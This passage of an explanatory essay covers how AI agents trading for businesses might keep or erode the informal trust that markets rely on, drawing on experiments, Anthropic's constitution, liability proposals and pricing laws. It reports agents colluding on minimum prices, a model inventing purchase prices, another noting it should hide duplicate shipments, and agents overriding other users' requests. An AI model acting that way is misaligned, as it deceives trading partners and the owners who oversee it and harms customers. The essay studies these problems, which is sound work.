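But agents may bring harmful customs of their own. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold identical goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and otherwise used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. On exclusion, Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models choosing between comparable products tended to prefer those that another model had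 described. A supplier who writes his own offers could therefore lose business to one who uses software to write them.

Favouritism can also arise without any human custom to copy. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, created small worlds of six agents that had to earn credits to keep running. In some worlds, an elected agent assigned the work. The elected agents gave themselves more work, and a few traded access to work for votes. Yet work went unassigned on fewer days in these worlds than in worlds where it was assigned at random, and the longest any agent went without work was shorter. The losers under such an arrangement might still prefer it to the alternative, as is often true of favouritism among people.

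## What could be built into the agents

An AI market agent has to be on its principal's side. The bakery's owner would object if her agent told the box supplier the most she could afford, or agreed to pay him more because he sounded tired. Lawyers owe the same loyalty to their clients. But the supplier trusts the bakery, so he ships before it pays and finds room for its rush orders. If the agent takes every advantage, the owner could lose that trust.

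### Loyalty and fair dealing

Suppose the bakery's contract fixes the price of 4,000 boxes a month. A fire at a paper mill then raises the supplier's costs by 5 cents a box for three months, and he asks the bakery to cover the extra $600 (4,000 × 3 × $0.05). The contract clearly allows the agent to refuse. Because the supplier has let slip that he would struggle without the bakery's business, the agent could even invent a cheaper quote and demand a price cut.

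If the supplier would repay the help with favours worth more than $600, a loyal agent with a long enough horizon would pay. The owner may also care what people think of her. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one participant told his agent that he was trading with colleagues and that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that bargained hard with his colleagues would have been disloyal to him. A longer horizon doesn't remove the conflict between loyalty to the owner and helping the supplier if the supplier is about to retire and won't be able to return the favour.

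Lawyers deal with this conflict by treating lies and gifts differently. They may not lie for a client, and they need the client's consent to forgive a debt. Under the same rules, the bakery's agent would refuse to invent a quote even if its owner wanted one, and would ask her about the $600. It can't ask about every small favour, so it also needs some guide to what she and the trade would accept.

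Considerate agents may do only slightly worse for their owners than ruthless ones. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for another. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were told to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with the stronger Opus produced a gain six times as large. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their owners' lists so that every agent could bring one home.

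Being considerate therefore cost little, though a firm with thin margins might still want the 0.02. The book market probably favoured ruthless agents, because after a one-off swap others have little chance to refuse to deal with them again. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm negotiators did better than cold ones, but Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated less with an agent that never protected itself.

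The agents' ignorance of their owners' wishes did more harm than their gentle bargaining, and Anthropic concluded that this ignorance was the main reason the market fell short. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

An agent's loyalty to its user can also hurt a group whose members' interests conflict little. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A single agent would not suit the bakery and its supplier, because it would know both sides' limits. Simpler changes also helped.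 When the researchers reran failed food orders, more succeeded if agents had to read their messages before ordering than if nothing was changed.

### Learning from disapproval

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2018 argument from incomplete contracts, thinks agents need normative competence, which is the ability to detect that others are sanctioning them, identify which of their actions drew the sanctions, and adjust their conduct. Sanctions include anything that makes an action worse for the agent taking it, such as criticism, a colder tone or a refusal to deal.

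Suppose the agent refuses to pay the $600, and the supplier then declines the bakery's next rush order. He may be punishing the refusal, or his machines may be busy. Say the agent began by putting a 30% chance on box traders condemning such refusals. Suppose also that a supplier declines a rush order 80% of the time if he condemns the buyer, and 20% of the time if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

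(0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

A second declined order raises the chance of condemnation to 87%. If condemnation costs the bakery $800 in lost favours, refusing pays only while that chance is below 600/800, or 75%. The agent would therefore refuse a similar request after one declined order and agree after two.

By then the agent has offended a good supplier to learn something an experienced buyer could have told it. Hadfield and her co-authors accept that an agent which can learn a rule only by breaking it will always do some harm of this kind. They propose that agents also consult bodies with the authority to settle doubtful cases. A trade association, for example, could run a service that predicts how a panel of its members would judge the refusal.

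Current agents have only parts of this ability. The agents in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations could detect a saboteur but needed instructions to adjust. In *Reading the Room*, agents could not tell which of their habits were being penalized.

Competence would not stop an agent from cheating when nobody can find out. Hadfield and her co-authors distinguish it from normative compliance, which they measure by counting every punishable act, including those that go unpunished. A merely competent agent could invent a quote that the supplier never checks and go unpunished, but the invention would still count against its compliance. They also want agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court judgments. Otherwise, as agents replaced the people who used to avoid such firms, firms would have less reason to behave well.

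All this depends on whose disapproval the agent counts, since a cartel such as a bid-rigging ring also punishes members who break its rules. The customers who overpay as a result may not object because they never notice. On Hadfield's account, the law of the wider community limits the norms of smaller groups within it, so an agent should give competition law priority over the cartel's disapproval. An agent that learned only from sanctions would still adopt harmful customs that are legal, such as giving orders to the buyer's old school friends.

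### Roles and terms that both sides could accept

An agent could follow the standards of a role instead of learning from whoever happens to punish it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, rather than with the preferences of one person or of humanity as a whole. They also argue that everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those standards.

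The bakery's agent does a job that purchasing managers already do. Suppliers expect a purchasing manager to bargain and to keep her budget to herself, but not to make up quotes. An agent aligned to that role would neither reveal the owner's limit nor lie about competitors. Because the role already includes duties to the other side, this resolves much of the conflict over loyalty. But people disagree about what a good buyer does. The purchasing agents and controllers Macaulay studied wanted different things from the same contracts, and suppliers would have disagreed with both.

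The standards of the role may not settle whether to pay the $600. For such cases, *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that an agent estimate what the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Reaching real agreement takes a lot of time and resources, so the agent would use shortcuts and save its more careful reasoning for cases that need it. It might apply a familiar rule to a small matter, such as splitting an unexpected cost, and work through each side's likely objections or ask the parties when more is at stake.

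The agent could ask what the bakery and the supplier would have agreed to before either knew whether the price of cardboard would rise or fall. They might have agreed to share any large change equally, in which case the bakery now owes the supplier $300. To check that it isn't choosing this rule for convenience, the agent can ask whether it would still accept the rule if the price had fallen by 5 cents and the supplier owed the bakery $300.

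However, the parties made an actual agreement, and it fixed the price. The supplier may have charged a little more from the start in return for bearing this risk, in which case the bakery would be paying twice if it paid extra now. The agent would have to know how the two sides reached the price to tell whether a hypothetical agreement fills a gap in the contract or overrides it. Levine and colleagues' approach does better with cartels, because customers are affected parties and would reject an agreement to overcharge them, but it protects them only if the agent includes people outside the negotiation.

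An agent also needs a fuller picture of its principal. A draft research agenda by Edelman and Tan criticises economics and game theory for modelling people as if shared norms and values did not shape their preferences. Such a thin model of the bakery's owner might record only that she chose the cheapest quote nine times out of ten. Edelman and his co-workers want "thick" models, which separate lasting values from passing preferences and show how a choice fits into a person's social life. A thick model of the owner might record that she chose cheap flour because all flour of that grade is alike, but that she wants to be a customer suppliers are glad to help. An agent using it would look for a way to help the supplier after the fire and still bargain hard for flour.

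Edelman and Tan hope that language models can gather such information by interviewing many people. Project Swap gives limited evidence of how accurate a short interview is. Its interviews were about taste in books, and people may find it easier to explain how they want to treat a supplier than which novel they would enjoy. But they may also say they treat suppliers better than their past orders show. The agenda proposes research and offers no evidence yet that agents with thick models negotiate better.

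### Written principles

A developer can also write down how an agent should treat people it doesn't represent. Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. It also asks Claude to avoid even white lies, and to be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too.

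After the fire, an agent following these principles would not invent a quote or reveal how much the owner could pay. It might tell the supplier that it has no authority to change the price but will pass on his request. The principles are less clear about whether it should take advantage of his remark that he would struggle without the bakery. Doing so would not require lying, and the owner could reasonably expect her agent to use what it knows, but the supplier would be unlikely to find it considerate.

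Anthropic seems to be working on such questions. Colliander, citing the Financial Times, writes that the company has consulted law firms about how lawyers push a client's case while still respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

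Lawyers' rules are less strict than the constitution. The American Bar Association's model rules prohibit a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. But according to a comment on the rule, negotiators do not ordinarily treat statements about price, or about what a client would accept, as statements of material fact. A lawyer might therefore be able to tell the supplier that the bakery "can't go above" the present price, even if it could, without breaking the rule. An agent held to stricter honesty would have to decline to discuss the bakery's limit, and an experienced opponent might draw conclusions from the refusal.

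Human firms have tried writing principles into their contracts. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019), the lawyer David Frydlinger and the economist Oliver Hart explain why this might work. When something unforeseen happens, each side tends to feel entitled to the outcome that suits it. Whoever is disappointed then holds back effort in ways the contract cannot prevent. Agreed principles such as loyalty and equity bring the two sides' expectations closer together.

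Suppose the supplier feels entitled to the full $600 and the bakery feels it owes nothing. If they settle on $300, each is $300 worse off than it thinks fair. If every dollar of disappointment leads a party to hold back effort worth 50 cents to the other side, their combined loss is $300. If both applied a principle of equity, the supplier might expect $350 and the bakery might expect to pay $250. They would still settle on $300, but their combined loss would fall to $50.

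For Frydlinger and Hart, loyalty is owed to the relationship, and it requires each side to take the other's interests as seriously as its own. That is much more than Anthropic asks of Claude, and it is possible because both parties have accepted the same obligation. A developer's constitution binds only one side's agent, and the supplier may not know what is in it. The mandate Anthropic has considered is also between a user and her own agent. The bakery and the supplier could instead write a page of shared principles and give it to both agents, so that each owner authorised the same restraint.

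The human evidence for guiding principles comes mainly from individual cases. In one, a health authority on Vancouver Island and its hospital doctors adopted them after a long conflict, but the two sides also talked a lot while drafting the contract. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the principles and how much from the talking, which two agents with a shared document would skip.

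### How far good conduct carries over

Written principles help only if training makes the agent follow them when profit is at stake. Anthropic wrote the constitution, but its model Claude Opus 5.5 still invented purchase prices in Vending-Bench. Two Anthropic publications from 2026 suggest why results vary.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training an agent on hundreds of cases in which buyers waived penalties for storm delays might therefore work no better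 after a flood than a written rule about storms. Explaining to the agent why buyers forgive such delays might work better.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training carry over, but Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to expect it. The dilemma tests did not involve months of dealing with a supplier, so a developer would have to check an agent's conduct in trade separately.

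An agent's considerate behaviour could also be pure imitation. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models showed consideration for other AI models in seven settings. The models often did, but the researchers note that they cannot easily tell whether consideration caused the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less to help and when the other model expressed more distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more regard for models from their own family.

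If these habits carried over to trade, the bakery should worry that its agent might go easy on a supplier whose agent ran on the same model, or give better terms to one whose agent pretended to be upset. The supplier should worry too, because an agent that is courteous only when courtesy costs it little will not be courteous when he most needs it. He can't see a human buyer's motives either, but he learns something about her when she keeps a promise at a loss. He could judge an agent the same way, by what it did when breaking its word would have been profitable.

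### Training on how the whole market does

The approaches described so far concern how an agent treats particular people. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) instead trained agents on what happens to a market as a whole. They call an agent's capacity to keep a market stable and honest "economic alignment", and tested it in two simulations.

In the first, called The Crash, five firms sell the same good for up to a year. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Customers look at a few of the firms and buy from the cheapest. Firms can undercut each other until they sell at a loss and most go bankrupt. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash failed, as did 67% of those run by GPT 5.4. Prices then rose to more than three times the unit cost, because the survivors had little competition left. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6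 failed, and they charged about twice the unit cost.

The second simulation, The Lemon Market, has twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars. One swindler controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars, worth $5,000, as much better ones. When the rating of one of his identities falls below 0.3, he replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8. When he controlled nine of the twelve sellers, he took between 10% and 17% of revenue. Honest sellers also lost business, because trading fell to six bids a round, from about ten when he controlled three sellers.

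Karten and colleagues combine the results into a single score:

EAS = ¼[(1 − b)(1 − σ) + d(1 − Φ) + m + p].

- b is the share of firms that go bankrupt, and σ is how much prices fluctuate.
- d is the share of the swindler's listings that buyers detect, and Φ is the rate at which they buy from him anyway.
- m is the rate at which the market survives, and p is the agents' profit.

All six quantities run from 0 to 1. If a fifth of firms fail, σ is 0.1, buyers detect 90% of the swindler's listings, Φ is 0.1, m is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the score is ¼(0.72 + 0.81 + 0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.71. The researchers scale each part against the best model they tested, so adding a new model can change the other models' scores.

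The first interventions changed only the agents' instructions. A "stabilizing firm" was instructed never to sell below cost or follow competitors' price cuts. When customers compared three of the five firms, giving all five these instructions cut the bankruptcy rate with Gemini to 7%. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even if every firm had the instructions. Shopping agents that check every seller could make a real market more like the second case. Another intervention, the "skeptical guardian", told buyers to compare each car's price and description with the seller's rating. It reduced the revenue share of a swindler who controlled half the sellers by about 30%.

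Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarding it for the results of whole simulated markets and making the markets harder as it improved. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, above Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT 5.4 at 0.38. Model size predicted scores poorly, since a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters beat a Gemma model with 27 billion. Most of the improvement probably came from The Crash. In The Lemon Market, the buyer detected 88% of the swindler's listings before training and 92% after.

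The high score is weaker evidence of good character than it looks. The small model had been trained in the same two simulations, while its competitors had not, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a test may improve little beyond performance on that test. Neither simulation includes a favour, an informal promise or a long-standing supplier, so an agent could score perfectly while collecting every penalty its contracts allow.

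The score also rewards high prices, because it includes the sellers' profit but not what customers pay. Five firms that all charged $5 for a $1 good, and never changed their prices, could get full marks on three of the four parts as long as customers kept buying. With about thirty customers a day, each of the five firms sells about six units, so overheads add 33 cents to the cost of each unit and a firm breaks even at about $1.33. The trained firms settled near $2, and they did not need all of the extra 67 cents to survive. If competitors agreed not to follow one another's price cuts, they would be fixing prices. The language models in Anthropic's pricing experiment colluded without any encouragement, so training such models for stability might make them collude more.

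Adding customers' savings to the score would help, and the reward for training the car buyer did include the buyer's gain. The developer would then have to decide how much a dollar saved by a customer should count relative to a dollar earned by a seller. Running the simulation can't settle this, because it depends on whose interests matter.

In the negotiation over the mill fire, an agent trained this way might pay the $600 if the supplier would otherwise close and leave the town with fewer box-makers. Other bakeries would share the benefit, so the owner might prefer that a competitor's agent paid. In The Crash, restraint hurt its owners less than this suggests. By the end of training, stabilizing firms survived 84% to 99% of the time, and the other firms' survival rate rose from zero to 68%. But the other firms ran on a copy of the original model that did not learn during training. Competitors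 who noticed that a firm never matched a price cut could take most of its customers by charging one cent less.

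## What market rules could add

A firm that restrains its agent gives up profit, while other firms get much of the benefit. Suppose twenty bakeries in a region buy from the same box suppliers, who ship before payment. One bakery's agent starts searching every invoice for a lawful excuse to pay less, which saves its owner $600 a year. The suppliers can't tell which other bakeries' agents will do the same, so they ask all twenty for deposits, which cost each bakery $50 a year.

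The owner is still $550 better off, while the other nineteen bakeries lose $950 between them. Her $600 came from the suppliers, so the market as a whole loses the $1,000 in added deposit costs. If all twenty agents did this and each raised deposit costs as much, every bakery would gain $600 and lose $1,000. But an owner whose agent stopped while the others continued would give up $600 to save $50.

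Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A more loyal agent or a longer horizon would not remove this one, because the owner's accounts do improve. A market rule could remove it by charging her for the harm or preventing it. Identity standards would also reduce the harm by letting suppliers trace each agent to its owner and ask her alone for a deposit.

Hadfield and Koh describe a similar problem in bargaining. A principal often gets a better deal by sending an agent who is less eager to agree than she is. She may struggle to find a person with the right amount of stubbornness, but she could choose a program's preferences quite freely. If both sides choose agents that rarely give way, they lose deals that both wanted.

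### Liability for what agents promise and conceal

Suppose the bakery's agent promises the supplier a year of orders if he buys a cutting tool for its cake boxes. The bakery's owner, who never approved the promise, then buys the boxes elsewhere. Liability rules determine who pays for the tool. They make broken promises less profitable even when no future business is at stake, and they give owners a reason to supervise their agents. In the die-roll experiments, many people asked a machine for profit and let it do the lying. They would have less reason to do this if they had to pay for the lies.

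Hadfield and Koh set out two possible systems. One would register every agent to a person or firm that is responsible for everything it does. This would be stricter than most existing law, which rarely holds people responsible for actions they could not foresee or prevent. A principal is normally responsible only for what her agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do, and a general instruction such as "get us boxes" leaves the limits of that authority unclear. Holding the principal fully responsible would protect the supplier, but it might deter small firms from using agents they cannot check.

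The other system would treat an agent as a legal person, as the law treats a company, so that the supplier could sue the agent itself. The agent would need assets that a court could seize, and the supplier could recover no more than those assets were worth. If the tool cost $5,000 and the agent held $500, he would get back a tenth of his money, and a dishonest owner could send out one poorly funded agent after another. Requiring every agent to hold $5,000 would cover the supplier's loss, but a small bakery may not have that much to set aside.

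*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a corporation. This suits a team that one firm runs, but it is harder to apply to rival sellers whose agents keep prices high just by watching each other, because those agents share no owner or funds.

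Responsibility also has to be divided between owners and developers. Tomašev and colleagues list reasons an agent might do harm, including a faulty model, a malicious request from its user, hacking by another agent, and unplanned interactions. A bakery that uses an agent has no way to repair the model behind it, while the developer can't control everything its customers ask for. Courts could hold the developer responsible when many owners' agents tell the same kind of lie under ordinary instructions, and the owner responsible when only that owner's agent does. They would need records from many firms to tell these cases apart.

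Concealment is harder to prove than a false promise because there is no message to use as evidence. An agent's records may supply the evidence instead, as when Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. But firms that expect a court to read such notes have a reason not to keep them, so liability for concealment would probably also require a duty to keep records.

Software can prevent some of these disputes. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software design addresses several worries about agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. He points in particular to systems where one program must send requests to another. For example, the supplier's server could refuse any year-long commitment until the bakery's owner confirms it, but it could not determine whether a friendly email about future orders was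 sincere.

### Disclosure of machines and personal prices

A firm may be worse off if it discloses that it uses an agent. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiments, people who knew that ChatGPT was making the decisions treated it worse than they treated a human partner. Part of the benefit of disclosure goes to human traders, because others then have less reason to suspect them of being machines. Firms that weigh only their own interests will therefore disclose too little, which is an argument for requiring disclosure.

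Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems designed to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines for breaking the Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The rule helps a supplier who reads the bakery's messages himself, but it helps him much less if his own agent reads them.

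Other laws deal with prices. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* separates American state rules on pricing with competitors' data, the issue in the RealPage case, from rules on pricing with customers' personal data. The latter protect the norm that a seller should not charge a customer more because he knows she can't easily go elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 bills on data-driven pricing introduced in 2026 and describes the three broad laws states had enacted by August. The table adds New York's earlier law, with details from PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* and MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

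| State | Takes effect | Main rule on personal data | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Already in force | Businesses must tell customers when an algorithm used their data to set a price | Attorney general, up to $1,000 per violation |
| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services may not use it to charge a consumer more for tax-exempt food | Attorney general, after 45 days to correct the violation |
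| Connecticut | 1 February 2027 | Retailers and food delivery services may not personalise prices, apart from openly posted discounts and some other exceptions | Attorney general |
| New Jersey | 1 August 2027 | Nobody may use it to vary grocery prices, up or down, apart from certain discounts and cost differences | Attorney general, and customers, who can sue for triple damages |

The wording of a notice affects how useful it is. New York's reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", so a customer can't tell whether her data raised or lowered the price. Connecticut will require some businesses outside its ban to post "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which gives her a reason to look elsewhere.

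New York may replace its notice with a ban. The legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026. If the bill becomes law, violators would face penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). The New York City Council approved its own ban in November on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods and services, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

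Bans can prevent sales that benefit both sides. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* gives the example of a sale prompted by a coupon for something the customer has not bought for months. Many of the new laws therefore exempt discounts. In Dubé and Misra's study, personalised prices left consumers worse off overall, although most of them paid less. Replacing those prices with a single price would have helped consumers as a group but made most of them pay more.

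These state laws also protect consumers, not businesses. If a seller's agent charged the bakery more for flour because it knew the bakery's usual mill had closed, it would break the same norm of fairness, but probably none of the four laws.

### Affordable ways to settle disputes

The bakery and the supplier may disagree about $120 worth of crushed boxes. If an arbitrator charges $400, neither side will hire one, and a stubborn agent can win by refusing to pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose a cheaper system with three levels. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious conduct. Automated adjudicators would then gather evidence and could temporarily freeze a payment or an account. Human experts would handle only the most complicated, unusual or costly cases.

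If the automated stages cost $2 a case and one case in ten also needs the $400 arbitrator, the average cost falls to $2 + $40 = $42, which makes the dispute over the boxes worth settling. The system would also support reputation, because other traders could act on findings instead of rumours, as New York's diamond dealers did.

Tomašev and colleagues' design depends on records that nobody can alter and that investigators can understand. It would also need protection against agents that file thousands of claims because filing is easy. Charging the loser a small fee would discourage them, but it would deter some honest traders too. An automated freeze could do more damage than the original dispute. If the system wrongly froze the supplier's account for a week, he might be unable to pay for cardboard.

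Cheap rulings could also damage long relationships. Bernstein's grain merchants wanted strict rulings only once a relationship was over. If the bakery's agent could get a ruling for a few dollars, it might ask for one after every late delivery, and the supplier would start to deal with the bakery as if the relationship were already over. The system could require the two owners to talk first, which would take time but give them a chance to settle the matter informally.

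### Keeping agent markets partly separate

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology text was priced at more than $23 million. Baronchelli compares this with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading made American share prices plunge and real trades went through at those prices. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. The market largely recovered within about half an hour of the crash starting. Tomašev and colleagues worry that markets of AI agents could fail just as quickly and cause the human economy to fail too.

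"Virtual Agent Economies" uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade, and "permeability" for how easily events inside and outside those markets affect each other. The paper predicts that a highly permeable sandbox economy will emerge by accident unless people change course. One of its proposed remedies is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. It also suggests pilot projects with narrow purposes, such as managing a campus's energy supply, before wider use.

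*Governing AI Economic Agency*, a workshop paper, treats the boundary as a set of gates that authorities could regulate separately, each with conditions on which agents may pass. For example, a new buying agent might be allowed to compare quotes immediately but to spend no more than $500 a day until it had a record of honest dealing. The spending cap would limit the damage from a fault or fraud.

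Separation also reduces the benefits of using agents. The bakery needs real boxes, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless. A single firm also cannot create a partial barrier alone. If the bakery limits its agent while its competitors do not, it may pay more for boxes without making the market noticeably safer. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe permeability as a collective action problem. In the United States, the industry has so far set the rules for agents' payments. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that a body with 40 members governs the payment standard and that the federal government has issued no rules.

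A barrier of this kind is better suited to stopping a financial crash than a loss of trust. A separate currency could keep losses among agents from draining the bakery's bank account. But a supplier who had learned from cheating agents to expect cheating from everyone would still expect it when dealing with people.

### Who should hold the power

The remedies described so far need institutions to run them. Hadfield and Koh point out that even a person's legal identity is an institution, which developed as trade and cities brought strangers together. Ancient Athenians had to register in their father's village unit before they could own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies today must register before they can sue, but AI agents have no equivalent legal identity yet.

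Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's record should last. A permanent record discourages cheating, but it could exclude an agent for one accidental breach and send all the business to a few agents with long histories. If agents can falsify their records, cooperation may collapse. A market could, for example, erase minor breaches after two years but keep proven fraud on record, though this would let some careless agents start again.

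Governments might license agents for sensitive work such as law or finance, much as they license people, or confine agents to approved platforms. Licensing would support general standards of conduct where a buyer has never dealt with the seller. It would also take time and money, favour large developers, and require regulators to keep up with models that change every few months. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public authorities or private bodies should do the licensing.

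Baronchelli is more concerned about who would control such institutions. He expects a few platforms to act as separate sovereigns, each governing its own agents tightly, rather than the single sovereign that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought could cure disorder. Nobody would be able to settle disputes between the platforms. He argues for giving different powers to different institutions, and uses markets as a model. His test is whether a person harmed by what many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

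Suppose the bakeries' agents come to treat a delivery two days after the due date as late, although no owner chose that rule. A supplier who complains to one bakery has little chance of changing the rule. If a single platform wrote the standard terms, ran the buying agents and judged complaints, he would be appealing to a company that profits from the buyers' business. An independent body with power over the terms would give him a better chance. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes software that separates rule-making, execution and judgment by design, although his foundation also promotes its own digital token.

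Dividing responsibility for automated trading can leave gaps. Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) presents an article by Lincoln Booth of Oxford on how British and European law divides this responsibility. Firms' duties can extend to their systems' foreseeable effects on a market, and trading venues can intervene once those effects appear. But separate systems that rely on the same models or signals can each act lawfully and still endanger the market together. Booth argues that the law does not clearly cover a group of systems that can be recognized as a crowd only afterwards. For Baronchelli's test to succeed, at least one institution would need to see the whole market and have the power to act on what it sees.

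### Could verification replace trust?

Markets may need less informal trust in future. A customer can buy from an unfamiliar shop, with no personal ties to its owner, because a card company may refund her and a court may enforce the sale. Such formal systems opened trade to people whom close networks excluded, and AI could extend them by making it cheaper to inspect deliveries and write contracts.

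Several experiments suggest that agents may trade very well under enforceable terms even if they cannot rely on each other's decency. When Brown and colleagues enforced quality perfectly, long relationships disappeared, but traders were no worse off. Fraud among GPT-4o agents fell sharply when dishonest sellers forfeited a deposit. In the hold-up game, AI sellers always adapted the product once the contract required the buyer to either pay the agreed price or go without it.

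AI agents might be able to verify each other's intentions. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs can read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. If one player changes its program to cheat, the other program defects, so neither player gains by making the change. People can't prove their plans to each other in this way. For AI agents to do so, each would have to know that the other was running the code it had shown, and someone reading the billions of numbers inside a language model would learn little about what it will do.

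Software can also prove a fact without revealing all the information behind it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a buyer's agent show that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its full budget. The seller could confirm that the buyer can pay without learning how much more to charge.

Verification is weakest when nobody can establish what good conduct would have been. Suppose the supplier advises the bakery to buy a stronger, more expensive box. The bakery can test the box's strength, but not whether the supplier believed the bakery needed it. In Erlei and Meub's repair market, sellers kept recommending profitable repairs even when buyers could verify which repair they had received.

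An agent could review the advice he gives to hundreds of bakeries and notice that he recommends the expensive box twice as often as his competitors. That would expose a crude cheat, but a cleverer one could match his competitors' average by giving honest advice to careful customers and bad advice to the bakeries least likely to question it.

Suppose the measurable features of the boxes are worth 10 a month to the bakery and supplier together, and the supplier's honest advice adds another 4, for a shared gain of 14. A verification system saves them 3 a month in disputes. If the supplier keeps giving honest advice, their gain rises to 17. But if the system makes it so easy to buy from strangers that he no longer expects to keep the bakery's business, he may stop advising honestly. Their gain would then be 13, less than they had without verification, even though the system works as intended.

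Heavy rules can also crowd out goodwill, as the day-care fine did, though results from Bartling, Fehr and colleagues suggest that trust can still matter under strong enforcement. The effect on goodwill depends largely on what a rule covers. The bakery is still free to be generous under a rule against inventing rival quotes, but it has less room to be if every late delivery carries a fee.

Permanent records could also discourage favours, if a court could later use the bakery's patience against it. A market could keep the records needed to prove fraud but bar arbitrators from using past leniency against the person who showed it. The grain merchants' arbitrators take a similar approach.
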